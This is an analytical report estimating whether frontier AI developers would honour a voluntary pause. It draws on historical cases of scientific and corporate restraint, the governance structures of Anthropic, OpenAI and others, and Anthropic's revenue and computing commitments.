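In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use published research on uranium fission to build an atomic bomb. He wanted physicists to keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British and American physicists agreed to cooperate, including Enrico Fermi, who had at first rejected the idea.

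Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in April. They thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and expected to lose credit and research money to whoever published first. The Americans then published too, and Joliot's next paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

By June 1940, as France was falling, American physicists had become more willing to accept secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them, and within weeks a committee of physicists controlled what the whole American field could publish. The government had declined to control publication itself. Fermi had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German scientists later wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and abandoned it, so the secrecy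 may have affected the war. But the physicists withheld only their papers and continued the research. The case is therefore some evidence about whether people will withhold a dangerous result, but very little about whether they will pause the work.

Molecular biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of them published a warning about it in September 1973. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, called the moratorium "universally observed". He had organised it himself, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies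 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* supports his claim.

The moratorium ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted to resume under safety rules. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how close they came to falling out. James Watson, who had signed the original request, wanted to resume without most of the proposed restrictions. Lawyers warned the meeting about lawsuits and government control, which made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the rules provisionally the next day and did not substantially relax them for almost four years, until the end of 1978.

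In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. According to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the researchers ended the pause after a year, before the United States had finished its new rules. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called this "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently compared the risks with the benefits. NIH funding restrained the researchers more than their own pledge did. Fouchier planned to restart work not funded by NIH within weeks, but neither he nor Kawaoka could resume their NIH-funded work.

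Geneticists had less success. Almost all of them seem to have held back from creating genetically modified children, but it took only one to break that restraint. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 agreed unanimously that it would be "irresponsible" to create such children without knowing that it was safe. In November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, had edited embryos that became two babies (MIT Technology Review, *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). The Transmitter reported that about 30 countries already prohibited this kind of editing. China imprisoned He for three years, but the idea has since attracted investors. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies working towards making babies from edited embryos, which remains illegal in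 the United States.

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned that such bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so spread without limit. Several of these scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms. Some of them later wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had halted. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that no major scientific body had declared a formal moratorium. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which does not outlaw privately funded work, as CITI Program notes.

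Of the cases in which scientists stopped voluntarily, mirror life is the weakest evidence, because probably nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. The researchers gave up a distant goal, which is much easier than giving up a working product. Some scientists also doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said he expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones.

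### When companies learned of a danger

Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol is probably the best-known voluntary stop by a company. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. Within about a week, the company recalled some 31 million bottles nationwide, worth more than $100 million. Rivals kept selling their own painkillers. Tylenol capsules returned later that year in tamper-resistant packaging and regained most of their market share within a year. The recall was expensive, but the company knew how to solve the problem, and few customers would have bought the old bottles anyway.

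DuPont's promise about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the closest match to a safety framework. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It did not define reputable evidence, and it decided for itself whether the condition had been met. In early March 1988, nearly three years after scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, three senators asked the company to keep its promise. Its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international scientific panel had reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

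DuPont might have been unconvinced until 1988, but by then it also had much less to lose than when it made the promise. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts from its rivals as well, and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell instead. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A developer that decides for itself whether a model has reached its trigger could put off the decision in the same way.

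Three technology companies limited police use of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon banned police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely. Civil rights groups had been asking Amazon to stop since May 2018. None of the three gave up much revenue, and Microsoft said it was not selling to American police at the time. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police.

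Cigarette makers did not stop voluntarily. In 1954, after experiments showed that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice, a vice-president of Philip Morris said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling something harmful. By the early 1960s, its own researchers were telling managers that smoke contained substances that cause cancer. The company kept selling cigarettes and publicly disputed the evidence for decades.

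DuPont was also slow to stop using PFOA, a chemical for making Teflon, so it accounts for two of the ten cases. By 1984 it knew that PFOA harmed laboratory animals and had reached drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Managers discussed reducing emissions, but the company kept using the chemical. When its supplier, 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont started making its own. It agreed to a phase-out only in 2006, under pressure from the US environmental regulator.

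| Case | How long the stop lasted | Main cost | Did rivals stop? | Did regulation loom? | What ended it | Counted as a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | No general stop in 1939; from June 1940 into the war | Credit for discoveries | Not in 1939 | No | Official secrecy replaced it | No, 16 months late |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Seven months | Delayed experiments | Yes | Yes | Agreed safety rules | Yes |
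| H5N1 flu, 2012 | One year | Delayed experiments | No known breach | Yes | The researchers' decision | Yes |
| Edited children, 2015 | Less than three years | Little for most scientists | All but one known group | Already illegal in some countries | He Jiankui's experiment | No |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nearly two years so far | A long-term goal | As far as is known | Yes | Still in force | Yes |
| Tylenol, 1982 | Several weeks | Over $100 million | No | Yes, on packaging | New packaging | Yes |
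| DuPont and CFCs, 1974 | Phase-out announced in 1988 | About 2% of revenue | Later, under a treaty | Yes | Became permanent | No, 14 years late |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | No announced end | Small | Specialists did not | Yes | No announced end | No, two years late |
| Cigarettes, 1950s | Never stopped | None, as sales continued | No | Not at first | Does not apply | No |
| DuPont and PFOA, 1984 | No voluntary stop | None at first | 3M did, from 2000 | Not at first | Does not apply | No |

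### Turning ten cases into a base rate

Four of the ten cases ended in a stop, a raw rate of 40%. For small samples, forecasters often use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a stop in the next case as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of stops and n the number of cases. Here it gives 5 / 12, or 42%. The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the evidence, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary stop and one imaginary failure to stop. This keeps a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it hasn't happened in a handful of cases.

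Even if all ten cases are relevant, independent and correctly coded, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 65%, which is the 90% interval under the same assumptions. Different choices about what to count move the estimate at least as much:

| What counts | Stops | Cases | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten cases as coded | 4 | 10 | 42% |
| Late stops also count (fission, CFCs, facial recognition) | 7 | 10 | 67% |
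| Mirror life left out | 3 | 9 | 36% |
| Companies only | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| Companies, without Tylenol | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| 20 unrecorded failures added | 4 | 30 | 16% |
| 20 unrecorded failures and 10 unrecorded stops added | 14 | 40 | 36% |

The rate also depends on what counts as one case. The forty scientists who signed the letter ending the H5N1 pause made one joint decision, so they should count as one case. Counting them separately would give 43 stops in 49 cases, and Laplace's rule would give 86%. But counting a whole field as one case is a poor fit for a forecast about one company. Geneticists count as a failure because of He, although a forecaster asked about any other geneticist would usually have been right to predict restraint. The company cases fit the question better, but there are only five.

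### Why famous stops are a biased sample

Voluntary stops are easier to find in the historical record than decisions to carry on. A voluntary stop has a date, a public statement and organisers who are proud of it. Berg wrote about Asilomar thirty years later, and business schools still teach the Tylenol recall. When a company reads a warning and carries on, historians can find out only if people are hurt and the company's papers become public. Much of what the public knows about cigarettes and PFOA comes from documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. If the feared harm never happens, or nobody traces it to the company, the decision probably stays unknown.

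The estimate of 16% therefore deserves attention. If another 20 failures went unrecorded, the six in the table would be 23% of the total. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it seems plausible that the record misses three failures out of four. Time's *Doomsday* found only one earlier example of self-policing like the 1974 moratorium, the physicists' attempt in 1939. Scientists and companies must have received many serious warnings in those 35 years.

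Some stops also go unrecorded. A manager who drops a project after a bad test result has no reason to announce it, so the last row of the table adds ten such cases. The sample probably still overrepresents stops, since people chose many of them because they were famous.

The base rate should include only cases where a warning reached somebody with the power to stop, because a frontier developer's own tests are supposed to put the warning in front of its leaders. Including every product that turned out to be dangerous would make the rate too low, since in many of those cases nobody knew of the danger. Including only cases where somebody had publicly called for a halt might make it too high, because people are more likely to call for one when they expect others to agree. Proving that a company's leaders received a warning usually takes internal documents, which tend to come from lawsuits against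 companies that carried on. A researcher who insisted on such proof would therefore overestimate how often companies fail to stop.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is the most direct attempt to collect cases of restraint. It looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of the harm to others. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimated that using such trials against COVID-19 would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A longer list of plausible but uninvestigated cases included CFCs and human genetic engineering.

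These cases are good evidence against the claim that somebody always develops a profitable technology. They cannot supply a base rate, because AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the times when restraint failed. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) also includes cases where people only hesitated or took some care, which is much less than stopping. Some of the temptations may have been weaker than they look. Nuclear plants are expensive, for example, so a government that cancelled one may have been glad to save the money. AI Impacts attributes the restraint in all three cases largely to outside pressure or institutions, such as local protests, environmental groups and ethics boards, and none of the cases involved a company keeping its own promise.

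### What made some stops last

Somebody other than the participants usually maintained the stops that lasted. NIH rules kept the Asilomar restrictions in place for years, and a treaty made the end of CFCs permanent. The H5N1 researchers could restart when they chose, except where they depended on NIH money. Frontier AI developers usually decide for themselves when to resume.

Having a safer alternative also made it easier to stop. Johnson & Johnson had sealed bottles, DuPont had new refrigerants, and the biologists at Asilomar proposed using weakened microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory. Chemists can still make useful mirror-image molecules without building a living cell. Cigarette makers, however, had no safe cigarette to sell. AI developers have an alternative when the danger comes from one function they can block, but not when they don't know how to control the model as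 a whole.

Stopping was also easier when it did not threaten the organisation's main source of income. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well on later disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicated them. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and police contracts for facial recognition were an even smaller part of Amazon's. Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more heavily on their most advanced models, so in this respect they are closer to Philip Morris.

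The 2026 Mint opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* suggests that the halt to mirror-life research held because of five conditions. Scientists in the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no country was racing to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. The article claims that AI meets none of these conditions.

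The comparison is right about money and national rivalry but too pessimistic about the size of the community. Many people work on AI, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so fewer people would need to agree than at Asilomar. The pioneers are not all unwilling to stop either, since OpenAI's chief scientist signed July's call for tools to slow automated AI research. A short stop can also hold under less favourable conditions than the article suggests. The biologists' moratorium held even though those at Asilomar disagreed sharply about the danger and Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique three months before they met.

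However, voluntary restraint can fail even in a small community. The physicists' plan in 1939 failed after a single team, Joliot's, refused. Joliot thought the danger was distant, expected somebody else to go ahead anyway, and feared losing the credit and the funding, which are all reasons an AI developer would recognise.

The starting estimate therefore depends on what the trigger demands. If a developer could meet the condition for resuming within weeks by making a repair it already understands, its position is similar to Johnson & Johnson's, and 42% is a reasonable starting estimate that may be too low. An open-ended pause on its main product is much more like the four company cases other than Tylenol, none of which produced a prompt stop. For such a pause, a forecaster should start nearer 17% and treat that figure as uncertain, because it rests on four cases, two of them from the same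 company.

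## Who inside a developer can order a stop, and who can overturn it?

The 17% starting estimate for an open-ended pause comes from companies where executives answered to directors and directors answered to shareholders. Anthropic has given some of the shareholders' power to trustees who own no shares, and OpenAI has given some to a charitable foundation. A forecaster should raise the estimate for these companies only if their overseers could make a reluctant chief executive stop, or if the structure protects a willing one from investors.

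### From a test result to an order

At all five developers, employees run most of the tests and interpret the scores, and the decision then passes to more senior people.

| Developer | Who assesses the risk and advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who can dismiss the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff, in Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board, most of whose members the trust elects |
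| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The company's board; for releases, also the foundation's safety committee | The company's board, whose members the foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff | A corporate governance body | Google's senior management | Google's senior management, under the board of its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | Its own staff | Senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who also controls the votes that elect the board |
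| xAI | Its own staff | xAI's staff, under Elon Musk | Musk | The board of SpaceX, xAI's owner, where Musk has extra votes |

A chief executive who wants to stop can usually do so without asking anyone, as Amodei did when he delayed training in November. The last two columns matter when the chief executive refuses to stop or when someone else wants to restart the work.

Anthropic's board could overrule Amodei, since directors have final authority over a company's business. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer decisions about dangerous models to the board. The directors might therefore have to raise the matter themselves, using information that mostly comes from the managers they would be overruling.

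### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore accept a pause that reduces profits, but they aren't required to order one.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to choose directors who will take the public purpose seriously. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus the company filed on 26 October, describes a special Class T share that lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust currently controls four of the seven seats. It began with one seat out of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and its power has grown in stages.

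Anthropic's trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it does not run the business or set strategy in the board's place. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the trust's direct power when it reports that the trust can stop company decisions. If Amodei refused to stop training a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they had elected. Those four could outvote the other three and order a stop, or replace Amodei. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the trust would need to replace that director first, and training could continue in the meantime. In a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others, which matters because losing a single vote would cost the trust its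 majority.

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including Amodei, jointly control a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share's number of votes adjusts to keep that percentage constant.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic buys it back for nothing 450 days later. The trust then keeps its seats and becomes the strongest single influence on the company.

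Until then, the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, so the trust's position in a dispute with the founders depends heavily on the employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry no right to profits but give them a vote on a few special matters. Thezvi reports that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The 2023 design already let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

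Outside investors have much less influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote, and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. If the founders ordered a long pause, shareholders could sell or complain but could not vote them out. This protection is the clearest way the structure makes a pause more likely, but it helps only if the founders want to stop.

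The structure gives less assurance if the founders want to continue. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders, so the people who decide whether to stop have come from the group that controls the Class F share. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

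The trustees are at least financially independent. They hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, the company said when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over whether a model is dangerous, trustees without technical expertise might defer to the company's researchers. Since April, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request outside reviews, which could give them a second opinion.

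The trust has not yet publicly forced Anthropic to stop anything. In February 2026 the company removed its general promise to stop, and the trust did not prevent this, although the board had to consult the trustees about such changes. This shows that independent trustees will not necessarily defend a trigger. It doesn't show that they are powerless, since they may have agreed with the revision.

### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

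OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business to raise money. In October 2025 it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court, but they agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, owned 26% of the new company but kept the power to appoint and remove all its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, so they would be harder to drop than a policy it had written for itself.

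The committee could keep a model off the market even if the chief executive had approved it, whereas Anthropic's trust has to work through directors. But the agreement gives the committee no equally explicit power to halt training. If Sam Altman insisted on training a Critical model, the foundation might have to replace the company's directors until it had a board willing to overrule him.

The foundation would find that difficult, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Altman was on both when OpenAI reorganised. Ellen Aprill, a charity law expert, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general partly addressed this by requiring the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends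 the company's board meetings but has no vote.

The committee is not known to have blocked a release that Altman wanted. It may never have needed to, or it may have persuaded him in private. Aprill noted that OpenAI has to publish so little about its governance that outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could recommend a pause, but he answers to executives who also have a search and cloud business to protect. They could overrule him without changing any safety policy, for example by moving the work to another team. But Google has other large sources of income, so it could afford a pause more easily than Anthropic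 or OpenAI could.

Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, though he owns less than 15% of the shares. He could order or refuse a pause even if every other shareholder disagreed. His record suggests that outside pressure has limited effect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Meta had resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years before agreeing in August to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

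xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June left Musk with extra votes as well as the post of chief executive. At both Meta and xAI, a forecast of whether the company would stop is largely a forecast about one person. Control by seven founders is somewhat safer, because four of Anthropic's could outvote a chief executive who had changed his mind about safety. But the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group in 2020, so a forecaster should not treat them as seven independent checks.

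### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They had full legal authority to do so, because the charity's board controlled the business and owed no duty to maximise investors' profits.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, was among them. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion and now looked likely to collapse. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.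 Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. No court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. On a pessimistic reading, any board that tried to impose a long pause would face the same threat of losing its staff, because employees would still have valuable shares and rivals would still want to hire them.

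The other explanation is that these directors failed to make their case. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and found in March 2024 that they had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a full chance to respond. It also found that they had lost trust in him, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to their decision. The employees therefore never had to choose between Altman and a documented warning about a dangerous model. Some might have chosen differently if they had seen test results showing that the next model could help cause a disaster.

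The lack of explanation probably made the revolt larger, but the money and Microsoft's offer would have mattered even if the directors had explained themselves well. A board that ordered a safety pause might also struggle to publish its best evidence, since details of how a model breaks into computer systems could help criminals. The episode gives good reason to doubt that a board's legal authority is enough to stop a developer when the chief executive, the staff and the investors all object.

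A board could make an order to stop more likely to succeed by not dismissing anyone, since employees loyal to the chief executive would have less reason to revolt. This works only if the chief executive complies. If a dispute at Anthropic ended with the trust's directors removing Amodei, the company could also lose his six co-founders, who followed or joined him once before.

### Why employees may resist a pause or demand one

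*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause would most affect the researchers who make models more capable. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections inside the company, so they can organise opposition. They also know enough to speed up a competitor's work if they leave. A developer that expects to lose them therefore has a reason not to pause. If it pauses anyway, its rivals may reach the same dangerous capability sooner.

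The post suggests warning staff well in advance, planning what each of them would do during a pause, and offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. A commenter added that companies should pay employees mainly in cash, because their shares could lose much of their value if the company stopped improving its models. In 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. This only partly reduced their exposure to a fall in the value of their shares.

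Another commenter thought the disruption would be manageable, because software companies often reorganise large teams and the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. The staff moves during Anthropic's training delay give this some support, but even counting planned moves, they involved only about 3% of roughly 5,300 employees. Those who moved also knew when the delay was due to end, which they would not know in an open-ended pause.

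Employees can also push a company towards stopping. They often learn of a danger before the board does, and they may be the only people who know that a manager has ignored a test result. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and staff can now make informal inquiries too. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These disclosures show that somebody was checking compliance, but the failures were small and admitting them did the company little harm.

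Resignations have drawn attention to safety problems without stopping a developer's work. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After a public outcry, OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements, which made it easier for others to speak. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same year and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI continued to train and release new models. When the people most worried about safety leave a developer, they lose their influence over its decisions, and the remaining staff may be less likely to support a pause.

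Open letters let employees apply pressure without leaving. Many signed July's *Pacing the Frontier*, so a board that ordered a stop today might get more support from staff than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. But that letter called for an international effort, which is much easier for employees to support than a stop at their own company alone, because competitors' employees would not share the loss.

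Anthropic's Class E shares could make employees' votes more favourable to a pause than one would expect from their finances. Staff who have pledged most of their shares to charity have the most votes and less personal wealth at stake. Some may still oppose a pause because it would leave less money for the causes they support.

### How much should governance change the estimate?

Overseers add to the chance of a stop only when the chief executive would not have stopped anyway. The increase is the chance that the chief executive would not stop, multiplied by the chance that the overseers would then want to, and by the chance that they would then prevail. If Anthropic's trust would want an open-ended pause in 30% of the cases where Amodei did not, and would prevail in 20% of those, it would add 0.83 × 0.30 × 0.20, or about 5 percentage points, to the starting estimate of 17%.

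| Case | Starting estimate | Overseers want a stop | They prevail | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-ended pause | 17% | 30% | 20% | 5 points |
| OpenAI, open-ended pause | 17% | 20% | 15% | 2 points |
| Anthropic, withholding until a known repair is ready | 42% | 30% | 30% | 5 points |
| OpenAI, withholding until a known repair is ready | 42% | 30% | 40% | 7 points |

These percentages are rough judgements. The chances of prevailing are low because no trust, foundation or committee at a frontier developer has publicly forced a long stop, and the one board that openly defied its chief executive lost within a week. OpenAI's figure is highest for withholding because its committee has explicit power over releases, and keeping one product off the market for a few weeks is less likely to provoke a revolt.

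Anthropic's founders could pause without fear of shareholders, which might justify raising the estimate for Anthropic by a point or two. Zuckerberg and Musk have similar protection, but that protection should not raise the estimates for Meta or xAI without better evidence that they would use it to stop. Google DeepMind's structure gives no reason to raise its estimate either.

If employees trust a company's reporting channels, the estimated chance that it would honour a trigger should be slightly higher, because managers would find it harder to overlook one. If those channels raised the chance of recognising a trigger from 80% to 85%, and nothing else changed, an estimate of 17% would rise to about 18% (17 × 85 ÷ 80).

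## How do investors, contracts and legal penalties affect the decision?

Anthropic's founders could order a pause without shareholders voting them out. But a pause would delay income from new models while the bills for computing power continued, and investors might sell their shares or sue. A company that breaks its published promises to avoid those costs risks a fine.

Anthropic is the most useful company to study here because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. Trading began on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

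### How much income depends on new models

Anthropic's prospectus reportedly attributes more than 80% of its revenue to models less than six months old. That figure probably overstates how much revenue a six-month halt would put at risk, because it partly reflects customers switching to the newest model whenever one is released. Without a new model, many would keep paying for the old one unless a rival released something better.

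Anthropic had a mild commercial setback in the third quarter of 2026. Thezvi thinks it lost ground because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue still rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to the amended prospectus that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic was still releasing models during this period, so a pause would probably hurt its business more.

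### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 47% in the next quarter, and a three-month delay to its new models removes all of that growth. The company would lose 0.47 × $16.96 billion, or about $8.0 billion, in revenue. The preliminary figures that thezvi used, $16.8 billion and 45%, give $7.6 billion.

Anthropic could easily absorb either loss. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, and almost the same amount three months later. A loss of $8.0 billion is about 6% of that. The share sale and a private placement then raised another $107.3 billion before fees, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), though a little of this went to the founders for shares they sold.

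The effect on profit would be smaller still. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for marketing, partners' fees and the computing used to serve customers. At that rate, losing $8.0 billion of revenue would reduce its profit by about $5.3 billion.

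A pause in training would also free some computers. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in that period went on training, research and internal use, while customers wanted more capacity than it could offer. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. If it had paused training, it could have served some of those customers on its own idle machines. Withholding a finished model would not free these computers, because training would continue.

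But the $8.0 billion estimate applies only if Anthropic catches up as soon as the delay ends. If every later model also arrives three months late, revenue stays three months behind where it would have been, and the gap in dollars widens as the company grows. The table shows the revenue lost over a year under different assumptions.

| Case | If revenue would have grown 47% a quarter | If it would have grown 20% a quarter |
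|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, then immediate catch-up | $8.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Three-month delay, never made up | $62 billion | $18 billion |
| Year-long pause, with revenue flat | $127 billion | $41 billion |

None of these figures includes customers who leave for good, a fall in the share price, or staff who move to a rival. These losses would probably be modest if everyone expected the pause to end in three months. If the pause lasted a year or had no end date, customers would have to make other plans, and assuming flat revenue would be optimistic.

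### How large are the computing commitments?

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing have ranged from $417 billion to about $800 billion, partly because the company left the total blank in its first public prospectus. It added the total in an amendment on 2 November and updated it on 10 November.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements with suppliers, without a further $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
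| $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September |
| About $800 billion | Outsiders' sums of the deals named in the October prospectus, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, 10 November |

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) attributes the lowest figure to Fortune and dates it to the end of 2025. That date looks wrong, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments were then only about $55 billion.

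The best figure is $900.9 billion, since it is Anthropic's latest and covers both purchases and leases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes that this excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed price. A table in the 2 November amendment gives only about $320 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), presumably because the table omits leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September.

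Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments comes due years from now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

### Why a long pause is a different problem

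Anthropic must make most of these payments whether or not it trains new models. In the September draft, about 80% of the spending was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Payments that are due either way are not a cost of pausing, so they give the company no direct reason to continue, but they do limit how long it can go without growing.

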